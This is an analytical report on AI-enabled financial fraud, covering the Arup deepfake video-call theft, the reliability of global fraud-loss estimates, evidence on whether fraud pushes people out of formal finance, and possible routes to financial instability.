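The best-documented deepfake fraud happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. In the middle of the month, a finance employee there received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reported.

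He then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer and several other colleagues he saw were all fakes. China Daily (2024) reported that the criminals had made the whole meeting in advance from publicly available video clips and an imitation of the officer's voice, so nobody on the screen could answer a question. The fake officer hid this by talking almost without a break. According to The Standard, the employee told police that the fake officer spent most of the meeting giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry.

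The criminals sent further instructions by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reported. Police received a report on 29 January and made the case public six days later without naming the company, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. It said the loss had not affected its financial stability and nobody had broken into its systems.

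AI mattered here mainly because it overcame the suspicion of a man who had doubted a written message. Criminals were already posing as company bosses, demanding secrecy and using mule accounts long before they could fake a video. The deepfake was also fairly limited, since a single question to the chief financial officer would probably have exposed it. But few junior employees interrupt a senior executive who is in a hurry, and the criminals evidently counted on that.

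The gang prepared the deepfake video for one employee of one company rather than for mass use, which is worthwhile only when the possible gain is enormous. In the profit model, the deepfake raised the chance of payment for a very large L, whereas chatbots mostly lower the cost of pursuing a small L.

More recent cases suggest that criminals are repeating the method. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* that US prosecutors announced charges in November 2026 against three people accused of taking about $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. The indictment alleges that they and their accomplices targeted thousands of companies. No court has convicted any of the three on these charges, and lawyers for one of them deny the allegations, according to Heaton (2026) in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*.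 Two weeks before the Bangkok meetings, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* that an Italian bank had lost nearly €100 million after its chairman believed he was dealing with a lawyer.

The American case also includes a handwritten script, described in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), that gave the target a reason not to check with colleagues. Heaton, a security consultant, argues that the fraud succeeded because the companies' procedures let a convincing voice authorise a payment. If the allegations are true, he is probably right that a call to a known number would have stopped many of the transfers, however good the imitation was.

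### Cheap labour and old methods

Some researchers think AI has had a modest effect on crime. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to study how criminals use it. They found a lot of excitement about AI but little disruption from it. Beginners got less from chatbots than from the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums, and many users complained that the main chatbots' safeguards were hard to get around. The makers of one widely reported criminal chatbot admitted that it was just an ordinary model without restrictions.

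Fraud was a partial exception. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had mainly affected areas that criminals had already automated, including fake social media accounts, approach emails and some romance scams. They are most sceptical about hacking, the subject of most of their examples. They also left out serious organised crime groups, which run the scam compounds. The latest posts they quote are from the end of 2025, so the study can't show what criminals have done with the much stronger models of 2026.

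The evidence from inside the compounds supports part of the sceptical case. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI to replace them, so the gangs gave their workers chatbots instead of dismissing them. Senior staff still handled the last stage, in which the victim sends large sums, because managers did not want a machine's mistake to waste weeks of preparation. For these gangs, the handling cost in the profit model had probably fallen somewhat by 2025, but far less than the tenfold drop in the invented example.

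*Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance* (Chang, Duflos and Chalwe-Mulenga, 2026) lists generative AI as one of five forces behind the rise in fraud, alongside social media, organised crime, fast payments and the growing use of consumer data. Several of these forces amplify each other. A criminal whose chatbot can talk to a thousand people still needs a platform to reach them and an account to receive their money.

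Forced labour may not stay cheaper than AI. Models are getting cheaper to run, while a scam compound has to keep paying for guards, food, bribes and new captives. Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure to speed up the switch to AI, because police can't raid software as they can a compound.

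## How much money is lost to fraud, and how much of it to AI?

Five figures for fraud losses circulated at the Bangkok launch, and they differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Four of them probably come from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit whose members include technology and payment companies. GASA surveys people in many countries about how much they have lost to scams, then scales up the answers to whole populations. None of the five separates out losses that involve AI.

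| Figure | Who used it | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5–1 trillion a year, worldwide | Georgieva | GASA's estimates for 2025 and 2024 |
| $1 trillion a year, "or three per cent of GDP" | Ekniti, the Thai finance minister | GASA's estimate for 2024, with a wrong percentage |
| More than $442 billion in 2025, worldwide | PostToday | GASA's estimate for 2025 |
| 67% of the world's losses in 2024, in Asia | Vitai Ratanakorn, governor of the Bank of Thailand | GASA's Asian estimate divided by its global one |
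| $88 billion in 2025, in Asia-Pacific | AsiaOne | Lower end of a UN range |

### Tracing the figures

Bangkokbiznews reported Georgieva's range without giving a source, and PostToday's account of her remarks leaves out the range. *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector*, a March working paper by IMF economists Tanai Khiaonarong and Shanyuan Zheng, cites GASA for worldwide scam losses of around $1 trillion in 2024, which matches the upper end of her range.

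The lower end of Georgieva's range is close to the $442 billion that PostToday gave for 2025, also without a source. GASA published the same number in its 2025 survey, so the range may be two successive estimates from one organisation, with the smaller one rounded up.

If so, the range obscures a sharp drop in GASA's estimates of global losses, from a little over $1 trillion in both 2023 and 2024 to less than half of that in 2025. A change in how GASA ran the survey or treated the answers is a more likely explanation than a real fall of that size, which police forces and banks around the world would probably have noticed. In that case, the drop doesn't show whether fraud is falling, and the earlier estimates look much less reliable.

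The 67% seems to come from the same surveys. Khiaonarong and Zheng cite a GASA estimate of $688 billion for 13 Asian jurisdictions in 2024, which is 67% of GASA's unrounded global total of $1.03 trillion. According to AsiaOne, the governor spoke of losses, but The Nation had earlier reported that his central bank's spokesperson spoke of two-thirds of "cases". These shares can differ, because a region with a few very large losses could account for most of the money but a minority of the cases. If the figure does come from GASA, the governor's version is correct.

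The UN figure, which has a separate origin, is the low end of a range that reaches $114.1 billion, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026). The estimate leaves out India, so "Asia-Pacific" is too broad a label for it.

The UN's range is hard to reconcile with GASA's $688 billion, which is six to eight times as large. GASA's figure is for a year earlier and includes India and Pakistan, but those differences would have to account for more than $500 billion. If the UN's range and the governor's 67% were both right, the world total would be only about $130 billion to $170 billion, far below the bottom of Georgieva's range, so at least one of these numbers must be badly wrong.

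### Three per cent of what?

AsiaOne quoted Ekniti as saying that digital fraud costs the world economy around $1 trillion a year, "or three per cent of GDP". ThaiPublica reported that he meant world GDP. That was about $117 trillion in 2025, so $1 trillion is roughly 0.9% of it, and 3% would be $3.5 trillion.

The percentage can't be right if the dollar figure is, and the minister may have mixed up two statistics. Khiaonarong and Zheng also report estimates that scams cost some developing countries between 2.5% and 4.2% of their own GDP, a range that includes 3%.

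According to Bangkokbiznews, the Bank of Thailand puts losses at up to 2% of GDP. The newspaper gives this figure next to Georgieva's global range but doesn't say whose GDP it refers to, what period it covers, or how it was calculated. It probably doesn't refer to world GDP, because 2% of that would be more than twice the top of her range.

If the figure refers to Thailand, it is about twelve times the country's recorded losses. Thailand's GDP is about 19 trillion baht a year, so 2% would be 380 billion baht. PostToday put recorded losses in 2025 at 32 billion baht (just under $1 billion), which is about 0.17% of GDP.

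Unreported fraud could explain a gap of that size, but only if people report a very small share of their losses. Canada's anti-fraud centre believes that people report just 5% to 10% of fraud and cybercrime, as Khiaonarong and Zheng note. If Thais reported the same share of their losses, the true total would be 320 billion to 640 billion baht, a range that includes 2% of GDP. In a survey in Singapore, however, 68% of scam victims said they had not told the police, so about a third had. At that rate, Thailand's losses would be around 100 billion baht, or 0.5% of GDP.

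Both calculations probably overstate the missing money, because they use the share of victims who report fraud as the share of losses reported. Suppose nine people lose $50 each and tell nobody, while a tenth loses $5,000 and goes to the police. Only 10% of the victims have reported, but the police know about 92% of the money. People are more likely to report large losses, so the records should include a larger share of the money lost than of the cases.

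Comparing losses with GDP can also mislead because GDP measures what people produce, while a scam moves money that somebody already has. If a retired teacher in Chiang Mai sends her savings to a criminal, the country produces no less that day. Fraud harms the economy less directly, for example when the money goes abroad, when banks hire staff to look for mule accounts, or when people avoid honest online shops. Bangkokbiznews reported that Georgieva asked her audience to imagine what the money could do for the economy if countries protected it. Preventing $1 trillion of fraud could help the victims a good deal, but it would not make the world $1 trillion richer.

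### Counting reports

Police forces and banks count the cases that reach them. The advantage is that each case involves a real person, who usually has a bank statement to show the loss. The Internet Crime Complaint Center, run by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), publishes the best-known figures. It recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, and Khiaonarong and Zheng note that about 83% of this, or nearly $14 billion, was fraud. The rest came from other internet crime, so newspapers that quote the full total as fraud exaggerate a little.

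In Europe, banks and payment firms reported €4.3 billion of fraudulent payments in 2022. These reports cover only payments that pass through regulated companies. They would leave out cash that a victim hands over, and they may not show what happens to money after a victim moves it to a crypto exchange.

International totals are much less reliable. Only 13 countries had given the UN Office on Drugs and Crime enough data on cyber-related fraud to track it over ten years. Legal definitions also differ, and some countries have no central place to report fraud. Khiaonarong and Zheng found that, among 38 countries, richer ones tend to record more cases per person. That may be because criminals prefer richer victims, or because people in richer countries are more likely to have somewhere to report fraud.

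India's banking statistics count a fraud in the year a bank reports it, which can be several years after the theft, and record the sum involved whether or not the bank lost it. A sudden rise could simply mean that banks were reporting a backlog of older cases.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, ranks cyber-enabled fraud among the world's most serious criminal threats, alongside drug trafficking and money laundering, according to RYT9. The ranking reflects the judgement of police forces and doesn't measure how much money is lost.

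### Scaling up a survey

Surveys include victims who never report the fraud. The Bank of Thailand found that about one person in three had lost money to financial fraud at some point, and that only about 11% of victims had phoned in time to have the money frozen, Bangkokbiznews reported in November. A third of the population is far more people than any police database contains, but the figure covers a whole lifetime, so it can't be compared directly with one year's police reports.

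Surveys are quite good at estimating how many people have lost money to fraud, but very poor at estimating how much they lost. In a hypothetical country of 50 million adults, each person in a survey of 2,000 represents 25,000 people. If 100 respondents each report losing $200 in the past year, their combined $20,000 becomes a national estimate of $500 million. If one more respondent reports losing $80,000, the estimate rises to $2.5 billion, and 80% of it comes from that one answer.

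Suppose this estimate is correct, and one adult in 2,000 does lose $80,000 each year. A survey of 2,000 people would include one such victim on average, but by chance it would include none about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time.

| Large losses in the sample | Estimate for the country |
|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion |
| One of $80,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Two of $80,000 | $4.5 billion |
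| One of $80,000, typed as $800,000 | $20.5 billion |

The underlying crime is the same in every row. The mistyped answer distorts the estimate most, and honest mistakes of this kind don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A respondent who adds a zero can raise the total by billions, while one who forgets a loss of $200 lowers it by only $5 million. Researchers can throw out extreme answers, but some of those come from the victims who lost the most. Changing the rule for which answers to keep could easily halve an estimate.

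Real surveys are about as large as the invented one. GASA's Asian estimate for 2024 is based on 24,731 people in 13 jurisdictions, an average of about 1,900 in each. If China had an average share, each Chinese respondent represented nearly 600,000 adults, and one person wrongly reporting a $10,000 loss would have added almost $6 billion to the total. Combining many countries evens out some of these errors, but the total still depends mostly on a few very populous ones.

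Other problems also tend to push the total up. People who have lost money may be more willing to answer questions about scams, and some will include a loss from two years ago because it still feels recent. They may also count a parcel that never arrived, which could be fraud or just poor service. But some losses go uncounted, because someone in the middle of a romance scam doesn't yet know she has lost money.

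Recorded losses are therefore best treated as a minimum, and survey totals as rough guesses that could be several times too high or too low. The world loses at least about $100 billion a year, based on the UN's lower figure for the part of Asia it covers and official American and European counts. A few hundred billion is quite plausible once unreported cases are included. The trillion-dollar figure is possible, but the survey method behind it produced less than half as much a year later. This evidence supports Georgieva's claim that the losses are large, but not her upper figure.

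### What would count as a loss to AI?

AI's share of these losses depends heavily on whether it includes all the money taken in frauds where criminals used AI at any point, or only the money they would not have taken without it. Suppose a gang takes $10 million a year with written scripts, then $11 million a year after giving its workers a chatbot. AI accounts for all $11 million under the first definition and $1 million, or 9%, under the second.

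The two definitions give very different totals in practice. Because the scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used chatbots daily, the first definition would count almost everything their operations earned, including money they would have taken without chatbots. The claim that AI makes fraud worse depends on the second definition, which is much harder to measure because nobody can observe what the same gang would have taken in the same year without AI.

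Some official complaint systems could estimate losses under the first definition by asking victims whether AI was involved, but most victims can't tell. A polished message looks the same whether a chatbot or a fluent speaker wrote it. In the voice experiments described earlier, listeners who were trying to spot fakes missed about four in ten clones.

Victims can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI when none was used. A father who has sent money to a stranger posing as his daughter may decide afterwards that the voice was a clone, when it was a woman imitating her on a bad line. Being fooled by advanced technology is less embarrassing, and he has probably seen deepfakes in the news. Publicity can therefore increase the number of complaints that mention AI even if criminals haven't changed their methods.

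Counts of such complaints will also overrepresent fake voices and videos, because victims notice them. Victims cannot tell when scammers use AI for translation and drafting, although these seem to be its most common uses inside the scam compounds.

### Do scams with AI earn more?

INTERPOL's finding that schemes using AI can be more than four times as profitable would show that AI caused the difference only if the schemes were otherwise alike. Imagine two large gangs that each make $4 million a year and eight small ones that each make $1 million. The large gangs buy AI tools first because they have the money and the technical staff. Even if the tools are useless, an investigator who compares the two groups will find that gangs with AI earn four times as much.

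The known AI cases are also skewed towards large losses, because police reconstruct a fraud in detail mainly when the loss is large. They learned a great deal about the fake video meeting that cost Arup HK$200 million, but they are unlikely to find out who or what wrote the messages in a $200 shopping scam. Even if criminals used AI equally often in both kinds of fraud, the known AI cases would have a much higher average loss than fraud as a whole.

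Better evidence would come from following the same gang over time. For example, financial records seized in a raid might show each team's takings before and after it started using chatbots. Investigators would still have to check that the gang had not also bought better lists of targets or moved its best workers to the new tools.

### Losses before and after cheap AI

One of the statistics most often quoted in Bangkok is that cyber-enabled fraud cases nearly tripled in a decade. PostToday wrote that this happened over the past decade. Khiaonarong and Zheng found the same increase, but between 2013 and 2022. Almost all of that growth came before ChatGPT made language models widely available at the end of November 2022. The two economists point to a sharp increase during the pandemic and suggest that industrial scam centres may explain it.

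American fraud losses have kept rising since 2022, but more slowly than before. The losses recorded by the FBI grew from about $3.5 billion in 2019 to about $10 billion in 2022, or more than 40% a year. They then grew about 27% a year, to $16.6 billion in 2024. AI may still have had an effect, because growth might have slowed further without it. But losses grew faster before criminals had AI, which makes it hard to attribute the whole recent increase to it.

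In several other countries, recorded losses have fallen. Singapore's scam cases and losses declined in 2025, according to Khiaonarong and Zheng, after the rise that the Financial Action Task Force reported. In India, online payment fraud surged in the year to March 2024 and declined the following year. Thailand's recorded losses dropped from more than 43 billion baht in 2024 to 32 billion in 2025, and were a little over 9 billion in the first half of 2026, PostToday reported. Fraudulent payments in Europe were roughly stable up to the middle of 2023, but those figures end too early to reveal much about AI.

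Data that the Payment Systems Regulator published in 2024 show 12% more cases of authorised fraud in Britain than in 2022 but 12% less money lost, so the average loss per case fell by about a fifth. Cheap AI could produce this pattern by making people with little money worth a scammer's time, as in the profit model above. But the pattern could also appear if banks got better at stopping large payments or if criminals turned to fake shopping offers, and it is impossible to tell from the totals which explanation is right.

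Criminals almost everywhere can use the same AI models, so if AI were the main cause of fraud, losses should have risen almost everywhere. Losses fell in some countries, which suggests that other factors, including what countries do to protect people, have mattered more so far. The falls may also mean that some gangs moved on to easier targets abroad, which would have increased losses there. Of the figures here, only Thailand's run into 2026, so most of the evidence predates this year's much more capable models.

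## Does fraud drive people out of the formal financial system?

Georgieva's fear that people will go back to keeping cash under the bed depends on a chain of events. Criminals defraud some people, and others hear about it. Both groups trust banks and payment apps less, so they use them less and eventually lose access to saving and credit. Each step needs its own evidence, because any one of them could fail to happen even if the others do.

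| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People lose money to fraud or hear about it | Surveys that reach people who never report fraud |
| They trust financial firms less | Their trust before and after, or a comparison with similar people whom the fraud didn't reach |
| They use accounts and digital payments less | Records or reports of what they did, since fear alone may change nothing |
| They lose access to saving and credit | Less saving or borrowing among the people who cut back |

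"Using accounts less" can also mean several things. A woman who loses money through a payment app might close her account, keep it but withdraw her wages in cash every month, or move to a rival app. Only closing the account takes her out of the formal financial system, although she would also lose some of the system's benefits by returning to cash.

### Losing money and hearing about it

For its Global Findex, the World Bank (2025) surveyed about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024 on how they use financial services. In low- and middle-income economies, 19% of phone owners had received a scam or extortion message from a stranger asking for money. Few of them paid; according to CGAP's *Findex 2025*, 2% of phone owners in Sub-Saharan Africa and about 1% in Latin America and the Caribbean lost money to scams in the past year, although scam messages are most common in those two regions.

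Surveys limited to people who use digital finance give much higher figures. In the *Gender and Consumer Protection Learning Agenda* (2025) from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a non-profit that runs field research in poorer countries, 56% of users in Kenya, 33% in Uganda and 26% in Nigeria said someone had tried to defraud them in the previous 90 days. In more recent national surveys that Chang and colleagues report, 15% of users in Rwanda and 14% in Kenya had lost money. Part of the gap probably comes from who took the surveys, since someone who makes payments by phone every day has more chances to lose money than someone who only makes calls.

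In all these surveys, far more people encounter fraud than lose money to it. If fraud drives large numbers of people out of formal finance, most of them must be leaving because they narrowly avoided a fraud or heard about one.

Chang and colleagues note that users in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda who had experienced attempted fraud or a loss from fraud tended to trust their providers less. But these surveys questioned people only after the event, so the distrust may have come first. Someone who already distrusts her provider may be quicker to recognise a message as fraud and remember it.

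### What people without accounts say

About 20% of adults without an account in low- and middle-income economies said in the Findex survey that they don't trust financial institutions. In Latin America and the Caribbean, about a third said so. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the survey asked mainly about mobile money accounts, which people can open with a phone company and use without a bank. There, 18% of adults without any account said they worried about safety, while 59% said they didn't have enough money to use one.

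Respondents could give several reasons for not having an account, which makes the answers hard to interpret. About 20% of Latin Americans without an account named both distrust and high costs. This was most of the people who named distrust. Even if they came to trust banks, the cost might still keep them from opening an account.

Distrust can have causes other than fraud. The World Bank suggests that it may partly reflect trouble understanding and anticipating fees. Its survey found that about a quarter of mobile-money users in Sub-Saharan Africa had sent money to the wrong person, and half of those never got it back. Losing money this way could put someone off mobile money just as a scam could.

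Women's World Banking cites field research by Accion, another non-profit, in which 62% of women who chose not to use digital financial services reported security fears. Among women who chose not to use formal banking, only 10% gave fear of fraud or scams as their reason. The two figures cover different groups and services, so the comparison is only suggestive, but surveys that measure only fear probably overstate how many people avoid formal finance because of it.

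Most of these people have never had an account, so fraud can't have driven them out, though it may have discouraged them from opening one. In the Findex, nearly a quarter of adults without a bank account in Latin America and the Caribbean said they used to have one, compared with 15% in East Asia and the Pacific and 10% or less in the Middle East, South Asia, and Europe and Central Asia. About 70% of adults in Latin America have an account of some kind, so former owners make up perhaps 7% or 8% of the region's adults. Fraud could have driven roughly that share out of banking for good at most, and the true share is probably much smaller. The World Bank suggests that people leave because of fees, bad service and products that don't suit them.

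### Using less, switching and stopping

In 2025, Peru's financial regulator surveyed 1,007 users of digital finance with CGAP's support, and 47% had encountered fraud in the past year. Chang and colleagues report that 25% used the services less, 11% stopped altogether and 17% changed their provider or agent.

It isn't entirely clear what these are percentages of. They are probably shares of the users exposed to various risks, since they add up to 53% and, according to the same passage, "more than half" of those users reported a negative impact. In that case, between 5% and 11% of all the users surveyed had stopped.

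Those risks included fraud, misuse of data, network failures and unclear terms, so someone who gave up on an app because it kept crashing would count in the same 11% as someone who left after a scam. "Stopped altogether" is also a puzzling answer from people surveyed as users. They may have dropped one service and kept another, or stopped only recently.

In Rwanda, scams were even more common, but fewer people seem to have changed their habits. The central bank's survey of 1,043 users found that 84% had received a fraudulent message or call in the past year. Only 28% said that fraud and other problems had affected their use of digital finance, and 10% of all respondents used it less, though not necessarily because of fraud. The survey would have missed people who had already given up digital finance, so the real effect could be larger.

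Small business owners may keep using services they distrust because their business depends on them. A shopkeeper in Lima, for example, may take payments by phone because her customers insist on it. Tanvi Jaluka and Lauren Perlik, in *The Hidden Cost of Digitization for Women Entrepreneurs* (2026), combined IPA's consumer surveys with one by the aid organisation CARE. They argue that avoiding digital tools leaves women with fewer markets and less access to formal finance, so women entrepreneurs have to weigh the risk of fraud with every online order.

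CARE's *Building Financial Resilience Against Digital Risk* (2026) surveyed 1,017 women and 99 men who own small businesses in Pakistan, Peru and Vietnam. Only three of the men were in Peru, so the survey can't show whether women there suffer more from fraud than men. CARE says the owners were taking part in a programme for growing businesses with at least one employee and at least two years of trading. The survey is therefore useful for learning how established owners cope with fraud, but it is poorly suited to counting those who gave up digital payments or closed their businesses.

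### What happens when fraud falls

Researchers can test whether fraud drives people out of the formal financial system by reducing fraud for a randomly chosen group and seeing whether that group uses financial services more than everyone else. Defrauding people to see whether they close their accounts would be unethical.

Women's World Banking describes a trial of this kind in Uganda with the phone company Airtel. People played games about fraud through automated voice calls, which work on the cheapest phones. Among players, 5.7% lost money to fraud, compared with 7.1% of those without the games, and the difference was larger for women. Players also trusted Airtel more and used digital financial services more. This supports the chain, but the games also taught people to protect their PINs and to complain when something went wrong, and that practical confidence alone could have increased their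 use of the services.

A larger trial in Ghana dealt with dishonest mobile money vendors, who run small shops where customers deposit and withdraw money at fees set by the phone companies. Annan (2023), in *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, studied 130 separate local markets and found that vendors overcharged on more than 22% of transactions and that 62% of customers distrusted them. In randomly chosen markets, customers learned the official fees, received a free number for reporting overcharging, or got both. The vendors knew that their customers had this information. Auditors then made real transactions to check what the vendors charged.

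Overcharging fell by 72%. Customers used mobile money 10% to 45% more, depending on the measure and the programme. They were 7.5 percentage points more likely to save with it and 6.8 points less likely to suffer a financial shock they couldn't cover. This is unusually good evidence that dishonesty in a payment system can reduce saving and leave poor households more exposed to financial shocks.

The trial provides weaker evidence about trust, because honest vendors are also cheaper. The average cost of a transaction fell from about 1.7% of its value to 1.1%, and Annan notes that the rise in use is in line with how customers respond to changes in mobile-money taxes and subsidies. Lower prices could therefore explain much of the increase. Overcharging is also very different from a scam, since a customer may lose a few cents to it many times without noticing, while a scam can empty her account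 at once.

Annan found no evidence that the number of customers changed. Existing customers did more business, which suggests that overcharging had made people use mobile money less without driving many of them away. Customers may also be less likely to return to cash if they can switch to an honest vendor nearby. In another experiment in rural Ghana, described in IPA's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*, researchers brought new vendors into some localities, and misconduct fell by half.

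The evidence on credit is thinner than on saving. Georgieva worried about street-food sellers' access to credit, but only about a quarter of adults in low- and middle-income economies borrowed from a formal lender in the past year. Most self-employed people who borrowed for their business used only informal sources, such as family or friends. A noodle seller who goes back to cash is therefore more likely to lose the chance of a future bank loan than to lose an existing one. To measure that loss, researchers would have to follow traders for years after a fraud and compare their borrowing with that of similar traders who kept using their apps.

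### Investors after the Madoff fraud

The best evidence that fraud changes the behaviour of people who lost nothing comes from wealthy Americans. In December 2008, investors learned that Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, had been paying his clients with other clients' money. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) used a court list of 10,276 victims to identify where they lived. It then compared investment advisers whose clients lived in areas with many victims to those whose clients lived elsewhere, before and after the news.

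After news of Madoff's fraud broke, investors in places with more victims withdrew more money from their advisers, most of whom had nothing to do with Madoff. Scaled up to the whole country, the withdrawals came to about $363 billion, of which the victims' own losses could explain less than 5%. The effect was strongest in states with both many victims and a large Jewish population. Madoff had mainly targeted the Jewish community, so this pattern suggests that distrust spread through personal contacts. The researchers found no sign that the money came back, even four years later.

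The financial crisis was frightening investors in the same months, which makes the effect of the fraud harder to isolate. Gurun and colleagues compared advisers based in the same county in the same year, allowed for changes in house prices, and matched places with similar wealth, age and religion, and the effect remained. The $363 billion figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, because it comes from applying one estimate to every adviser. Other versions of the calculation gave between $318 billion and $430 billion.

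The investors moved at least 27% of that money, or nearly $100 billion, into bank deposits. In postal areas where at least one victim lived, deposits rose by about 4% more than elsewhere. One investment adviser's fraud therefore brought new money to banks, which people evidently still trusted. The researchers couldn't trace the rest, but nothing in their results suggests a rush into banknotes. Clients withdrew much less from advisers who also helped them with financial planning, perhaps because they knew those advisers better.

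The study supports Georgieva on how distrust spreads, but not on where people then move their money. American investors could leave their advisers but stay in the formal system, where the government insures deposits up to a limit. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 20% of adults have only a mobile-money account, so a trader among them who loses faith in it may have only cash to fall back on.

Scams may also spread distrust less readily than Madoff's fraud did, because his victims' names were public and newspapers covered the story widely, while someone who has lost her savings to a romance scammer may not even tell her sister.

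### Accounts and payments kept growing

Findex data confirm the growth in account ownership that Kant described in Bangkok. In low- and middle-income economies, the share of adults with an account rose from 42% in 2011 to 75% in 2024. The share who made or received a digital payment rose by 27 percentage points over the past decade, to 61%. In 2024, 40% of adults saved in an account, up 16 points from 2021, which the World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025) calls the fastest rise in more than a decade.

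Instant payments have spread quickly too. Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020, now reaches 76% of the population, according to Women's World Banking. Chang and colleagues call instant payments a growing target for scams and cite an estimate by the security company Outseer that money mule activity on such systems rose by 57% in 2023.

Between 2021 and 2024, the share of adults with a mobile-money account rose from 27% to 40% in Sub-Saharan Africa and from 22% to 37% in Latin America and the Caribbean. These were the largest increases of any region, even though phone owners in these two regions receive the most scam messages. Any deterrent effect of fraud was therefore weaker than the appeal of cheap and convenient payments. This doesn't show that fraud is harmless, because new users attract criminals.

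Having an account is weak evidence of trust, however. About three-quarters of people who receive government payments in these economies get them through an account, and a pensioner may have little choice about that. She can still withdraw all the money the day it arrives and pay for everything in cash. The World Bank sees signs of this in the Middle East and North Africa, where most account holders both deposit and withdraw money once a month.

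In 2024, about 6% of adults had accounts but hadn't used any of them for a year, much the same share as in 2021. That share should have risen if fraud were making people abandon their accounts without closing them. Many of the adults with only unused accounts live in India.

### Groups that averages can hide

Account ownership can rise even as some people leave the formal financial system. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 have accounts. Over three years, 120 people open their first account and 50 close theirs after scams. Ownership rises from 60% to 67%, and surveys at the start and end of the period would show only the increase. To find the 50, researchers would have to interview the same people twice or ask people without accounts whether they had closed one and why.

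Comparing groups gives partial evidence. Women's account ownership in low- and middle-income economies rose from 66% in 2021 to 73% in 2024, which shows no sign of a general retreat. The gap in account ownership between richer and poorer adults widened to 12 percentage points over those years, but it was about as wide in 2017. The World Bank's comparison by age puts everyone over 24 into one group, so growth among people in their thirties could hide a fall among pensioners.

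Some changes would not appear in account ownership figures. Thai traders who refused bank transfers after account freezes still had accounts, and so does a woman who keeps her banking app but is now afraid to buy anything online. Large surveys are therefore good evidence against a mass departure, but they could easily miss a retreat by the elderly or by past fraud victims.

### Does AI make people more likely to leave?

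None of these studies separates AI-driven fraud from other fraud. The Madoff and Ghana research predates chatbots, the Findex interviews took place in 2024, and the Peruvian and Rwandan figures combine fraud with other problems. They can help show how people react to fraud in general, but not whether a cloned voice frightens them more than an ordinary scam call.

Researchers could test this by adapting the Madoff method. If criminals used cloned voices against customers of one bank in a few towns, and the local press reported it, researchers could use the bank's records to check whether customers there made fewer digital payments than those in similar towns. Comparing these towns with ones where the press had reported an ordinary phone scam would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of fraud.

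Such a study would measure the effect of people's beliefs about AI, since victims often can't tell whether criminals used it. Beliefs can do damage even when they are wrong. Before Annan's trial, customers thought overcharging was more common than it was, and better information improved their opinion of the vendors. Similarly, alarming stories about deepfakes could make people avoid digital payments even where AI has added little to losses.

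## Could fraud threaten the stability of the financial system?

Financial crises usually start when large losses hit many institutions at once, or when people fear they will. A scam takes money from one household, and the bank that carries the payment often loses nothing. For fraud to endanger the whole system, the separate losses would have to pile up in the same place or frighten people who have lost nothing. This could happen in five ways, each with some precedent, though mostly on a small scale or without AI.

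| Route | What has happened | What is plausible or conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Victims spend less and miss loan payments | Albania, 1997 | Conjecture for a large, rich economy |
| Fraud losses exhaust a bank's capital | One small bank in Kansas, 2023 | Conjecture for a large bank |
| False messages start a bank run | Bulgaria, 2014, without AI | Plausible with AI |
| People stop trusting a payment system | Brazil, briefly, in 2025 | A lasting loss of trust is conjecture |
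| Criminal money distorts a small economy | Cambodia | Plausible in other small countries |

### Victims who stop spending and repaying

A family that loses its savings spends less and may miss a loan payment. In Britain, fraud losses are too small to affect the national economy much. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted £1.17 billion stolen through payment fraud in 2024, or about £40 per household.

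Some families lost everything, which the average does not show, but the people hurt most by a modest loss owe little of the country's debt. The poorest fifth of households owe 8% of consumer credit and 3% of mortgage debt, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Only 0.9% of mortgages had arrears of more than 2.5% of the balance, close to the long-run average. If fraud were pushing many borrowers into default, that share should have risen.

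Much larger losses can bring down a government. In the 1990s, about two-thirds of Albania's population invested in pyramid schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' money. The schemes came to owe the public nearly half of a year's GDP. Most stopped paying within a few months of each other, and in 1997 the country fell into riots in which about 2,000 people died, according to a later IMF account. Victims of today's scams, by contrast, discover their losses at different times, and most people never lose anything.

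Scams cost some developing countries an estimated 2.5% to 4.2% of GDP. Losses that large could slow an economy, particularly if the money goes abroad. But such estimates can be several times too high, and nobody has yet traced a recession to online scams.

### Fraud losses beside bank profits

Banks absorb losses first from their profits and then from their capital, the part of their funding that belongs to shareholders. The Bank of England reported in July that the seven major UK banks paid their shareholders £7.7 billion in dividends and share buybacks in the first quarter of 2026. That is more than six times the value of fraud recorded in all of 2024.

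| Major UK banks | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Recorded payment fraud in Britain, 2024 | 1.2 |
| Ten times that amount | 11.7 |
| Payments to shareholders in a typical year | about 33 |
| Shareholders' capital (rough estimate) | 200 or more |

The yearly payments of about £33 billion are four times the quarterly average of £8.3 billion over two years. The capital estimate is based on the banks' yearly return of 15.3% on tangible equity, a measure of shareholders' capital. If the banks earn at least the £33 billion they pay out, their tangible equity must be at least £217 billion.

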